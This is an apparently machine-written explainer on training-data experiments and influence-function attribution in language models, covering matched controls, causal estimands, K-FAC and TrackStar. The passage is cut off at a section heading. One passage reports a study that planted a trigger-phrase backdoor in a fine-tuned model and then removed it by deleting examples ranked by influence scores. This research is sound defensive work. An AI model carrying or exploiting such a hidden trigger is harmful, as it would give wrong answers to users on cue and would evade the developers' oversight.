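# Training-data experiments in language models: targeted interventions, random controls and influence estimates

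## What is a training-data experiment?

In a training-data experiment, researchers change part of the text a language model learns from, train the model again, and measure how the result differs. A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next word of a text; chatbots run on large ones. The model learns grammar and facts from an enormous collection of text, and it is usually unclear which parts of the collection produced which abilities.

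Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a clean experiment of this kind in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*. They trained small models on about 2.4 million sentences of English Wikipedia and tested them on pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" and the same sentence ending in "herself". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they selected the 60,000 sentences (about 2.5% of the text) that a mathematical estimate ranked as most helpful, leaving out sentences that contained the construction itself. They deleted those sentences and trained again from the same starting weights, with the data in the same order. Then they did the same with 60,000 random sentences that matched the selected ones in length and had similar word frequency. Deleting the selected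 sentences reduced accuracy more than deleting the random ones for every phenomenon in all five models. The difference ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12.

Deleting the 60,000 high-ranking sentences is a targeted intervention, meaning a change to training examples that the researchers believe cause a given behaviour. Deleting the same number at random is the random control. It is also a matched control, because Dai and colleagues chose random sentences similar to the targeted ones in length and word frequency. The model trained on the full text is the reference model. Without the control, a fall in accuracy would be hard to interpret, since a model with less text to learn from may get worse whichever sentences were removed.

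### How a language model learns from text

The corpus is the body of text used for training. Software first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("unhelpful" might become "un", "help" and "ful"). The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes pretraining as learning about language and the world by repeatedly predicting tokens in vast amounts of text.

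The loss measures how bad a prediction was. For a single token it is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the text so far is "The square root of 4 is" and the model gives "2" a probability of 0.5, the loss is about 0.69; at a probability of 0.01 it is about 4.6. Training adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, to lower the average loss over the corpus. The gradient lists how fast the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, and the training program uses it to choose which way to move the weights. Influence scores depend on the fact that each training example has its own gradient, and so its own effect on the weights.

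One training step is one adjustment of the weights, computed from a batch of text. Many of these experiments use the Pythia models, an open family. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) reports that each Pythia model trains for 143,000 steps on batches of 1,024 sequences, or roughly 2 million tokens per step and 300 billion in all. The developers saved 154 checkpoints per model, which are copies of the weights at particular steps. Checkpoints make many experiments practical because a researcher who has one, along with the internal state of the training program and the original order of the data, can restart from that step, change the next stretch of text and retrain over that stretch alone.

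Training also involves chance. The seed is the number that fixes the random choices of a run, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. Van der Wal and colleagues trained nine extra runs at each of five model sizes, changing only the seeds. Overall accuracy was similar in nearly all of them. On individual questions from two science tests, however, runs of the same size agreed only moderately, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A new seed therefore changes many of a model's answers even when the corpus stays the same, so Dai and colleagues had good reason to keep the starting weights and data order fixed.

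Pretraining starts from random weights. Fine-tuning continues training a pretrained model on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as instructions paired with suitable responses. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that Olmo 3, a recent family of open models, used 5.93 trillion tokens in pretraining and 45 billion in post-training, the stage that includes fine-tuning. An experiment on fine-tuning data therefore takes much less compute, but it addresses a narrower question, because the model already had most of its abilities before the experiment began.

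### Attention heads, induction heads and in-context learning

Some training-data experiments measure a component inside the model, usually an attention head, as well as the model's answers. Most current language models are transformers, networks that process text in successive layers, each containing several attention heads. At every position in the text, a head assigns weights to that position and the ones before it, then brings in information from those with high weights. Different heads develop different functions during training.

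The induction head is the best-studied kind. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, gave the standard account of it. Suppose that a text contains token A followed by token B, and that A turns up again later. An induction head makes B more likely as the next token. It needs a partner in an earlier layer to do so:

1. The earlier head copies into each position the identity of the token just before it. The position holding B now also carries the information that A preceded it.
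2. At the second A, the induction head gives a high weight to positions whose preceding token was A. That leads it to B.
3. The induction head copies B forward and raises its probability as the next token.

Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a model with induction heads tends to continue with "sat on the mat". The same rule applies to any tokens. Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by feeding the model a repeated sequence of random tokens, so that memorised phrases can't help.

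Copying of this sort is a simple case of in-context learning, the ability of a model to use examples or patterns in its prompt without any change to its weights. Researchers measure in-context learning in two ways. Some put a few worked examples of a task in the prompt and test the model on a new case. Olsson and colleagues preferred to measure how much better the model predicts tokens later in a text, by subtracting its loss on the 50th token from its loss on the 500th. They proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning. They had strong causal evidence for this in small models made only of attention layers, but their evidence in large models was mainly correlational.

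Later work on larger models strengthened the link. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, switched off a small share of the induction heads in two models with 8 and 20 billion parameters. Performance on abstract pattern tasks fell by up to about 32%, nearly to the level of random guessing. This intervention on finished models shows what the heads do, but not which training text produced them. Finding that out requires changing the text while the heads are forming. Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads appear after about 2.5 billion tokens, and van der Wal and colleagues note that this falls near step 1,000 in Pythia. The formation window, the stretch of steps in which the mechanism appears, is therefore a tiny part of the run.

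### Observing, estimating and intervening

A claim that certain data cause a behaviour can rest on a correlation, an influence score or retraining. Papers sometimes treat these as interchangeable, though each measures something different.

A correlational study tests whether a behaviour and a feature of the data go together in existing corpora and models. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) give a classic example in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. For each trivia question, they counted the training documents that mention both the subject of the question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born. BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

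It is harder to tell which feature of those documents matters, because features of text tend to occur together. A corpus with many documents about Dante will usually also have many that mention both Dante and Florence. Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy also correlated with simpler counts of documents mentioning the subject, or of documents mentioning the answer. These correlations disappeared among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents. Someone who had counted only mentions of Dante would have found a real correlation and could easily have concluded, wrongly, that any text about Dante teaches a model his birthplace.

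A correlation can even have the opposite sign from the causal effect. In *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks*, Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026) trained models on strings generated by small artificial grammars, for which the correct probabilities are known exactly. In one set of experiments, they sampled corpora from hundreds of random grammars and counted how often a given symbol occurred. The models' error on that symbol at first rose with the number of occurrences, up to about 250. When the researchers set the number of occurrences themselves, error fell as the number grew. The first curve was distorted because the grammars that rarely produce the symbol happened to be easier to learn. In the notation of causal inference, the first procedure estimates E[M | D ∈ P], the average performance M among datasets D that happen to have property P. The second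 estimates E[M | do(D ∈ P)], the average performance when an experimenter gives the dataset that property.

An influence score estimates how much one training example affects a chosen behaviour, without retraining the model. Roughly, it estimates how the behaviour would change if that example counted for slightly more in training. Testing every sentence in the corpus of Dai and colleagues by deleting it and retraining would take about 2.4 million training runs for each model, whereas computing the scores requires one trained model, its gradients and an approximation of how the loss curves around the final weights. But the estimate concerns a small change in emphasis, and Dai and colleagues caution against reading it as a direct prediction of what retraining without the sentence would do. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) used influence scores to trace induction heads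 to training text, then compared targeted with random changes to that text. They say that the scores "do not inherently imply causality". A high score is best treated as a hypothesis about causes, and the scores help researchers choose which hypotheses to test with a training run, using fairly little computation.

Retraining directly tests what a model would have done if its data had been different. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) define the causal effect of a property of the data as the measurable change in behaviour after a controlled change to that property. By this definition, the property need not be the only cause of the behaviour, and the behaviour need not disappear when the property is changed. They used checkpoints of OLMo 2, an open model, to study facts the model had just learned. For each fact, they replaced the documents in the preceding stretch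 of training that mentioned both of its halves, such as Paris and France. These made up between 0.5% and 4.7% of the documents. After retraining, accuracy on the targeted facts was lower, but still 31 to 67 percentage points above the score from always choosing the most common answer. The replaced documents had therefore contributed to the model's accuracy, but so had something else, perhaps mentions from earlier in training.

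Even with retraining, a change to the data can work as hoped while the explanation that motivated it is wrong, as Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*. If deleting legal documents harms a model's grammar, the cause might be the loss of their long sentences, their vocabulary or their repetitiveness. The experiment shows that the deleted documents mattered, but another experiment is needed to test which of their properties was responsible.

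### Why researchers want to know

One motive is scientific. Interpretability researchers can often describe what a component such as an induction head computes, but that description does not explain how the component formed.

Developers have more practical reasons. If a model produces toxic text or repeats stereotypes, finding the responsible data might let them fix the problem at its source. Nadkarni and colleagues reduced gender bias in OLMo 2 by swapping the pronouns in documents that mentioned stereotyped professions. Deleting whole documents can be less effective than a finer intervention. Matlin and colleagues discuss a 2025 toxicity study by Coalson and colleagues, in which dropping the 10% of documents with the highest influence scores cut toxicity by no more than 10%, while suppressing particular tokens during training cut it at least fourfold.

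The same methods might help developers choose better data for the next model. Matlin and colleagues favour this use, but say that selection rules derived from influence scores should beat less compute-intensive filters when both are given the same total compute, including the compute used to find the rules. They also warn that a model may have little left to learn from the text that influenced it most in the past.

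Another reason to trace a model's outputs to their sources is to give writers credit. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) points out that writers have little say over the use of their work in training and little income from it, while users cannot easily tell when a model's output borrows from someone. Tracing could help both groups, but the paper describes the problem as largely unsolved, in part because commercial developers do not disclose their training data. A causal effect may also be the wrong basis for payment. If fifty websites carry the same report, deleting any one of them will probably change nothing in the model, so a scheme that paid by the measured effect of deletion would pay the reporter who wrote it first almost nothing.

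## Which causal effect is being measured?

Deleting all fifty copies of that news report, rather than just one, might remove the fact from the model altogether. Both experiments would correctly measure how the report affected the model, but they compare the original training run with different alternatives. Every effect of training data is a comparison between one training process and another that differs in some stated way.

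*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) defines the effect of training on a passage x as Y_c(x; g) − Y_c(x; ∞). The first term is the model's performance on x at step c, given that it trained on x at step g. The second is its performance on x at the same step if it had never trained on x. Researchers can measure only the first term in the actual run, so they must either retrain without x to obtain the second or estimate it.

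The difference is the estimand, the exact quantity a study sets out to measure. The procedure for approximating it is the estimator. Two methods may therefore rank training examples differently because one of them approximates badly, or because they have different estimands and would disagree even without approximation error.

### Behaviour, change and process

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, argue that researchers too often blame such disagreements on approximation error. They define an effect by a specification S = (B, P, T), where B is the behaviour measured, P is the change made to the training example, and T is the training process that follows the change. The effect of training example k on test case q is then

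I_S(q, k) = E[B(q; θ_k^cf) − B(q; θ_D)]

- θ_D stands for the weights of the model trained on the unchanged dataset D.
- θ_k^cf stands for the weights that process T produces after change P to example k ("cf" is short for counterfactual).
- B(q; θ) is a number that measures how a model with weights θ behaves on q, such as its loss on a question.
- E is the average over any randomness in training or evaluation.

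A positive value means the change increased B. If the change deletes an example and B is accuracy, a helpful example has a negative value.

Even a simple behaviour allows several choices of B. Dai and colleagues scored each pair of sentences as a pass or a fail. They could instead have measured the gap between the two probabilities, which a deletion can narrow considerably without changing any of the pass/fail scores.

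For the change P, Matlin and colleagues distinguish three options. Removing a document z changes a metric f by f(θ_−z) − f(θ). Reweighting the document has the effect ∂f(θ_ε)/∂ε at ε = 0, the rate at which the metric changes as the document's weight rises slightly above 1. Replacing one mixture of sources, w, with another, w′, changes the metric by f(θ_w′) − f(θ_w). An estimate for one of these actions does not justify conclusions about another. For instance, the reweighting effect is a slope at the current corpus, so it predicts the effect of a large change poorly if the metric's response is nonlinear.

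The process T covers everything that happens after the change, which might be retraining from scratch, restarting from a checkpoint, or taking a single extra step. In *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) study how the final loss changes when an example is removed from one particular step and the rest of the run uses the same data in the same order. Under this definition, two identical copies of a document can have different effects because the model is in a different state when it trains on each one. An early document about quantum computing has less effect on the final model if many similar ones follow, because the model can learn the same things from them.

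The effect of a training example is also harder to define when a model generates its own training data, as in reinforcement learning, where it trains on its own scored attempts at a task. Removing one attempt changes the model, which would then have made different later attempts. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) distinguishes replay, which keeps the later data as it was, from an intervention in which the changed model collects new data. It gives a simple example, with a learner choosing between two options, in which the two effects have opposite signs. A claim that an attempt "helped" such a model is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether the later data is kept or collected again.

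### How much the specification matters

Li and colleagues tested whether these distinctions affect results by varying one part of the specification at a time. They used logistic regression, a simple classifier, on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing. Because this model has a single best setting of its weights, they could compute counterfactual models very precisely. Each run used 20,000 training pictures, and they ranked 1,000 of these by their effect on each of 1,000 test pictures.

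They compared rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of training examples that appear in the same order in both rankings minus the share that appear in opposite orders. A tau of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no relation and −1 means reversed order. They then ran a similar check on a small neural network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of objects and animals.

| Part varied | Comparison | Tau, FashionMNIST | Tau, CIFAR-10 |
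|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | loss and soft margin | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Behaviour | loss and hard margin | 0.747 | 0.944 |
| Behaviour | loss and logit | 0.408 | 0.501 |
| Change | removal and a small extra weight (0.001) | 0.914 | −0.052 |
| Change | removal and a large extra weight (0.1) | 0.771 | 0.060 |
| Process | one training step and five steps | 0.957 | 0.970 |
| Process | one training step and re-optimisation | 0.043 | 0.058 |

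The logit is the raw score that the model gives a class before converting scores to probabilities. The hard margin subtracts the highest score among the other classes from it, and the soft margin takes all the other classes into account. Many researchers would consider either the logit or the loss a reasonable measure of how well the model classifies a picture, but on FashionMNIST, ranking by logit instead of loss reverses the order of about 30% of pairs.

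Loss and soft margin agree perfectly because each is a strictly monotonic function of the other. Li and colleagues prove that such a transformation cannot alter the ranking when the change and the process stay fixed, but their proof compares single counterfactual models. When a study averages over seeds, the ranking can change because the average of the transformed values generally differs from the transformation of the average.

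The training process made the largest difference. Rankings based on one step and on full re-optimisation were almost unrelated, with about 52% of pairs in the same order. The comparison is imperfect because the re-optimisation score is a formula for an infinitesimal change in weight, whereas the single step was finite. The CIFAR-10 removal results also need some caution, because removal and extra weight agreed on the sign of the effect in only about 5 to 11% of cases, while unrelated scores would agree in roughly half. Some shared drift during the extra optimisation may have outweighed the effects of individual pictures. The FashionMNIST figures are more reliable, and are enough to show that exact answers to different questions can give different rankings.

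In one language-model experiment, the choice of behaviour measure affected which faulty training examples the influence scores could find. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model, on 5,000 school science questions with worked explanations. They had put a wrong answer in 500 of the examples and an explanation from another question in 500 more. Influence scores for the answer token were good at finding the wrong answers, while scores for the loss on the explanation did little better than chance. The explanation-loss scores were better than the answer-token scores at finding the mismatched explanations.

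They also trained the model to give a wrong answer whenever a trigger phrase appeared in a certain context, which worked about 81% of the time. They then deleted the 500 examples ranked most responsible by TracIn, a method that adds up gradient comparisons over several checkpoints, and retrained. When TracIn measured influence on the logit of the wrong answer, the trigger's success rate fell to about 5%, as low as after deleting all the poisoned examples directly. The rate stayed near 80% when TracIn used the loss on the explanation instead. A suitable measure was not enough on its own, since three other scoring methods left the rate at about 80% even with the answer logit.

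### One run or many possible runs

The E in the formula involves another choice. Each seed gives a different model, so the effect of a deletion can refer to all the models that training might have produced or to one particular model.

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, take the first view. They treat training as drawing a model at random from a distribution that depends on the dataset. For a training example z, they define the distributional influence as

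DistInf(z) = Δ(m_#μ_D ‖ m_#μ_D∖z)

Here μ_D is the distribution of final models after training on D, and D∖z is the dataset without z. The measurement m could be a model's loss on one question, in which case m_#μ_D is the distribution of that loss over seeds. Δ is a measure of difference chosen by the researcher, such as the difference in means, the difference in variances, or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other.

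The choice of Δ can change which example ranks as most influential. Mlodozeniec and colleagues repeatedly fitted curves to a small artificial dataset. Deleting one data point shifted the average prediction at a chosen location more than deleting any other. Deleting a neighbouring point shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions vary far more from run to run. Comparing only the means would miss most of the effect of deleting the neighbouring point.

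Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, take the other view, which they call single-model data attribution. They hold the initial weights and the order of the data fixed, so that the final model depends only on which examples are present and how much weight each has. Their reason for doing so comes from splitting the expected error of a prediction in two:

E[(f̂(w) − f(w))²] = (f̂(w) − E[f(w)])² + E[(f(w) − E[f(w)])²]

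In this formula, w lists the weight of each training example, f(w) is the output of a model trained with those weights, and f̂(w) is the predicted output. A better prediction method can shrink the first term. The second term is the variance between seeds, which no prediction based on the data alone can reduce. Fixing the seed makes this variance zero, so it is possible in principle to predict the effect of a deletion exactly. MAGIC, a method for this setting, comes close to exact prediction for small random deletions.

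The single-run effect is the right quantity for questions about a model that already exists. If a deployed model gives dangerous advice, investigators want to know whether this model would have done so if it had been trained without a certain document. Knowing what an average model would have done is of limited help. Dai and colleagues also compare single runs in their experiment, which fixes the starting weights and data order.

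The distribution of effects across runs is the right quantity for deciding what to include in the next corpus, because nobody can control how chance will affect the next run. General scientific claims also require the distribution. "Text of this kind teaches models grammar" describes what training tends to do, and a large effect in one run could be peculiar to that run. The spread of the distribution also matters to a developer who wants training to give reliable results.

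Ilyas and Engstrom point out that averaging perfect single-run predictions over many seeds gives the average effect, but a method that predicts the average perfectly may still be wrong about any particular model. Mlodozeniec and colleagues note that removing one example from a large dataset shifts the distribution of outcomes across runs so little that it takes many runs to detect the shift. They conclude that poor agreement with a single retraining may reflect noise in training rather than a fault in the influence score.

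Some studies average over the rest of the data as well. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) defines memorisation of a text as the expected accuracy on that text of models trained on it, minus the expected accuracy of models not trained on it. Both expectations average over training randomness and random subsets of the corpus. The result is more general than that of an experiment on one fixed corpus, but it is less direct evidence about that corpus.

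### Necessity, sufficiency, speed and final level

"These data cause the skill" can mean that the model would not have learned the skill without them, that adding them would produce the skill, that they make it appear sooner, or that they make the finished model better at it. Researchers need a different comparison to test each claim.

The theory of causation has precise definitions for the first two. Let X be 1 if the data are in the corpus and 0 if they are absent, and let Y be 1 if the model has the skill and 0 if it lacks it. Y₀ is the outcome the run would have had without the data, and Y₁ the outcome with them. *From Plausible to Causal* (2026), a paper on simulating online communities, gives the standard formulas:

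- Probability of necessity: PN = P(Y₀ = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1). Among cases where the data were present and the skill appeared, this is the probability that the skill would have been missing without the data.
- Probability of sufficiency: PS = P(Y₁ = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0). Among cases where both were absent, this is the probability that adding the data would have produced the skill.

These probabilities are hard to estimate in most fields because researchers cannot observe both outcomes for the same case. A patient, for example, cannot both take a drug and not take it. *Probabilities of Causation* (2013) points out that observed frequencies alone do not determine these probabilities, even without confounding. They are easier to estimate for language models, because a researcher can fix the seed, train with and without the data, and see both outcomes for what is otherwise the same run. Repeating this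 over many seeds gives PN, the share of successful runs that fail when the data are removed.

Deletion experiments test whether the deleted documents were necessary for a model's behavior, and the answer depends on what else is in the corpus. If a corpus contains fifty copies of a news report, each copy has a probability of necessity close to zero, although the probability for all fifty together may be close to one. A null result from deleting a few documents is therefore weak evidence that their content is unimportant.

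Testing sufficiency requires the opposite experiment, in which researchers add the data to a corpus that does not already produce the skill. The result again depends on the background. Matlin and colleagues note that some data become useful only after a model has learned certain prerequisites. Advanced material might do nothing when added to an early checkpoint but work at once when added to a later one.

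The size of an effect, and even its sign, can change during training, which necessity and sufficiency don't capture because they treat a skill as present or absent at one moment. Lee, Smith and colleagues showed this in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025), using a small network that learned the features of animals and plants. They removed one item, retrained, and compared the loss on the other items at every step. The example "dog" helped the network learn about "sparrow" early on, when it was separating animals from plants, but made this harder later, when the network was separating mammals from birds. Removing an item for only a short stretch of training had the largest effect during the stage when their influence estimate peaked.

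Effects can also fade. Lesci and colleagues estimated how much training on a passage improved Pythia models' predictions of it. Without retraining, they measured the improvement since just before the model saw the passage and subtracted the improvement on held-out text over the same steps. All the batches they studied showed some effect immediately after training, but many no longer had a statistically significant one by the end of the first pass through the data, at step 95,000. The last batches had the strongest remaining effects. A study that tested only the final checkpoint would have missed many of the earlier effects.

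How fast a model learns is easy to confuse with how well it performs at the end of training, as an invented example shows. Suppose researchers want to know whether text with nested brackets teaches a model to close brackets correctly. They train a model for 20,000 steps and test whether it prefers the right closing bracket to a wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. They then delete all the nested-bracket text from the corpus and retrain. As a control, they also retrain with the same amount of randomly chosen text deleted instead.

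| Step | Unchanged corpus | Nested brackets deleted | Random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 61% | 50% | 60% |
| 4,000 | 90% | 58% | 89% |
| 8,000 | 95% | 90% | 95% |
| 20,000 | 96% | 96% | 96% |

Without the nested brackets, the model takes 8,000 steps to reach 90% instead of 4,000. Random deletion causes almost no delay, so the amount of text removed does not explain the difference. All three models still finish at 96%. In these runs, the nested-bracket text sped up learning and was necessary for reaching 90% by step 4,000, but it was not necessary for having the skill at the end and had no measurable effect on the final level. It is unknown whether this text is sufficient to teach the skill, because nobody added it to a corpus that fails to do so.

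A team that stopped training at step 4,000 would see a gap of 32 percentage points and might conclude that models need nested brackets to learn this skill. If it saved only the final checkpoint instead, it would see no gap and might conclude that nested brackets are irrelevant. In both cases the team would have measured its estimand correctly but claimed too much. Reporting the whole learning curve avoids both mistakes. Even then, a tie at 96% could hide a real difference if the remaining 4% of test items are faulty or impossibly hard, so a harder test would be worth adding.

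It also matters how much of training the deletion covers. In this example the text was absent throughout training, so the model must have learned the skill from something else. If the researchers had deleted nested brackets only from the first 4,000 steps, the model could have learned the skill from those that came later. The same final score of 96% would then give no evidence that other text can teach the skill.

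## How does an influence function score training data?

The standard formula for influence scores is the influence function. Statisticians developed it in the 1970s to measure how strongly a single observation affects a fitted model, and Koh and Liang applied it to deep learning in 2017. The derivation takes only a few lines of calculus, but it relies on assumptions that usually don't hold for language models.

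### Deriving the formula

Let R(θ) be the average loss over the N examples in a corpus for a model with weights θ, and let L(z, θ) be the loss on one example z. Suppose that training has found the weights θ̂ that make R as small as possible. The function f(θ) measures some behaviour, such as the log-probability of a certain answer. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, and Chen and colleagues both give the standard derivation:

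1. Give z a small extra weight ε. Training now minimises R(θ) + εL(z, θ), and the best weights become θ(ε). Setting ε = 1/N adds a second copy of z, and ε = −1/N removes z.
2. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so ∇R(θ(ε)) + ε∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0.
3. If ε is small, the new weights are close to the old ones, and ∇R(θ(ε)) ≈ ∇R(θ̂) + H(θ(ε) − θ̂). H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of R, which records how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. The term ∇R(θ̂) is zero because θ̂ is a minimum.
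4. Solve for the shift in the weights: θ(ε) − θ̂ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂). Using the gradient of z at θ̂ instead of θ(ε) makes a difference only of order ε².
5. By the chain rule, the change in f is the gradient of f times the shift in the weights. Dividing by ε gives the influence of z on f:

I(z) = −∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

The vector −∇L(z, θ̂) is the direction in which a gradient step on z would move the weights. Multiplying by H⁻¹ accounts for the rest of the corpus, so the weights move little in directions where the average loss rises steeply and further where it is nearly flat. The gradient of f then converts this movement into a change in behaviour. Removing z should change f by about −I(z)/N.

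The product ∇fᵀH⁻¹ does not depend on the training example z, so researchers can compute it once for each behaviour and then take its dot product with the gradient of each training example (multiply matching entries and add the results). Grosse and colleagues describe this reuse as one of the method's main computational advantages over retraining.

Papers differ in their sign conventions. In the formula above, a positive score means that giving z more weight raises f. If f is the log-probability of the right answer, a helpful example has a positive score. If f is the loss on a test question, the same example has a negative score because it lowers the loss. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, and Dai and colleagues use a loss for f but write the formula for removing an example, which drops the minus sign and makes helpful examples score positive again. To interpret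 a score, a reader needs to know what f measures and whether the formula describes adding or removing the example.

### A worked example

If a model with a single weight θ is fitted to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the loss is half the squared error, L(z, θ) = ½(θ − z)², the best fit is the mean, 4. The gradient of the loss on 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, and the Hessian is 1, so the influence of 10 on the fitted mean is 6. Removing 10 corresponds to ε = −1/4, so the formula predicts a shift of −1.5, from 4 to 2.5. The mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2, so the true shift is −2.

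The gap arises because the formula extrapolates from a tiny change in weight to a complete deletion. For this model the exact shift is 6ε/(1 + ε), and the formula keeps only 6ε. The missing denominator accounts for the curvature that the number 10 itself adds or removes. After the deletion only three points determine the mean, so it moves further than the formula predicts from the curvature of all four. Adding a second copy of 10 makes the formula overestimate the shift, predicting a rise of 1.5 when the mean rises by 1.2.

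The choice of f can add another error. Let f be the loss on a test value of 2. This loss is 2 at the original fit. The formula predicts that removing the value 10 changes the loss by −3, which would make it negative, but the true change is −2 because the new mean equals the test value.

Deleting one of N numbers shifts their mean by N/(N − 1) times the predicted amount. The true shift is a third larger than predicted when N = 4, but the difference is negligible when N is 2.4 million. Deleting many numbers together makes the difference noticeable again. Removing 60,000 of the 2.4 million would shift the mean about 2.6% more than the sum of the individual predictions. The error can be much larger in a neural network, where the gradients and the curvature both change as the weights move.

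### Approximating the curvature

The Hessian of a model with D weights has D² entries. Dai and colleagues trained small models, with about 67 million weights each, but the Hessian of one would still have about 4.5 quadrillion entries. Storing it at four bytes per entry would take 18 petabytes, and inverting it would take on the order of D³ operations.

The influence formula requires only the product of the inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, with a gradient. Older methods refine an estimate of this product step by step, but that can take thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient. Grosse and colleagues instead used a version of K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which replaces the Hessian with a matrix that is much easier to invert. This let them compute influence scores for models with up to 52 billion parameters.

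K-FAC starts from the Gauss–Newton Hessian, G. This is a simplified form of H that treats the network's outputs as a linear function of its weights, and it never has negative curvature. K-FAC then makes two more simplifications:

- It treats the layers as independent, setting the curvature between weights in different layers to zero. Each layer then has its own block of G.
- Within a layer, the gradient is a product of the incoming signal a and the gradient s at the layer's output. K-FAC assumes that a and s are statistically independent. The block then becomes A ⊗ S, where A is the average of aaᵀ, S is the average of ssᵀ, and ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of A by the whole of S.

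The inverse of A ⊗ S is A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹, so a program only has to invert A and S. For a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, A and S have about 590,000 entries each, while the full block has about 348 billion.

EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version of K-FAC, keeps the main directions of curvature that K-FAC finds but measures the curvature along each one directly from gradients, which requires another pass over the data. The correction may not matter much for ranking. Sindlinger and colleagues found correlations of at least 0.97 between K-FAC and EK-FAC rankings of sentences. The choice of gradient compression scheme had a larger effect, with correlations as low as 0.20 between some schemes. This comparison used only 16 pairs of test sentences per grammatical phenomenon, so the exact figures are uncertain.

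Even after the curvature problem is solved, an influence function still requires a gradient for every training example. Computing these over a full pretraining corpus takes about as much compute as pretraining the model. Grosse and colleagues tried two ways to reduce this. First, they scored only the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the test prompt, which risks missing text that is related in meaning but uses different words. Second, they compressed the gradients of many test prompts to fit in memory together, then scored the training text against all of them in one pass.

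Scoring still takes far less compute than testing the scores. Dai and colleagues used 190 GPU-hours to compute influence scores and about 5,700 hours on a faster type of GPU to train their 275 models, almost all of which were for retraining tests.

### Gradient similarity, TrackStar and normalised scores

The approach that needs the least compute, gradient similarity, ignores curvature by replacing H with the identity matrix. The score is then the dot product of the training example's gradient and the test example's gradient. In the example with the mean, this changes nothing because the Hessian is already 1. In a language model it can change the scores a great deal, because every direction gets equal weight, whether moving the parameters that way would raise the loss on millions of other examples or affect few of them.

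Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, developed a compromise called TrackStar. It processes the gradient of every training and test example in four steps:

1. Divide each entry by √V, the typical size of the gradient for that weight. The training program already keeps an estimate of V.
2. Use a random projection P to compress the result to about 65,000 numbers. Random projections roughly preserve dot products, so researchers can store the compressed gradients once and reuse them for any test question.
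3. Multiply by R^(−1/2), where R is a matrix that records which gradient directions are common in the training examples and the test questions (it is unrelated to the average loss R(θ)). This gives less weight to directions that all the questions share, such as those that reflect the wording of a question template.
4. Scale the result to length 1.

The score of training example z for test question q is the dot product of G(z)/‖G(z)‖ and G(q)/‖G(q)‖, where G(z) = R^(−1/2) P(∇L(z, θ)/√V). Chang and colleagues used this method to score all 365 million passages in the training corpus of a model with 8 billion parameters. The stored gradients took up 87 terabytes.

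Scaling to length 1 turns the dot product into a cosine similarity, which measures how closely two gradients point in the same direction, regardless of size. Chang and colleagues found that without this normalisation, long, irrelevant passages often ranked near the top because they have large gradients. To test the effect, they trained the final model for one more step on a highly ranked passage and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. The average rise was 0.04 percentage points with neither normalisation nor step 3, 1.95 points with normalisation alone, and 2.11 points with both.

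Dai and colleagues also normalise each score by dividing it by √(gᵀBg), where g is the gradient of the training sentence and B is the EK-FAC approximation to H⁻¹. This is the length of the training gradient after adjusting for curvature. They do not divide by the length of the test gradient, but this does not affect the ranking because that length is the same for every training sentence.

A normalised score no longer estimates the size of an effect. The example with the mean is an extreme case, because each gradient has only one entry, and scaling it to length 1 leaves only its sign. The numbers 1, 2 and 3 would all get the same score, although removing 1 shifts the mean three times as much as removing 3. With millions of weights, the gradient's direction still carries plenty of information, so normalised scores can rank examples usefully. But their sum does not predict the effect of deleting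 a group of examples.

### Aiming the formula at one behaviour or component

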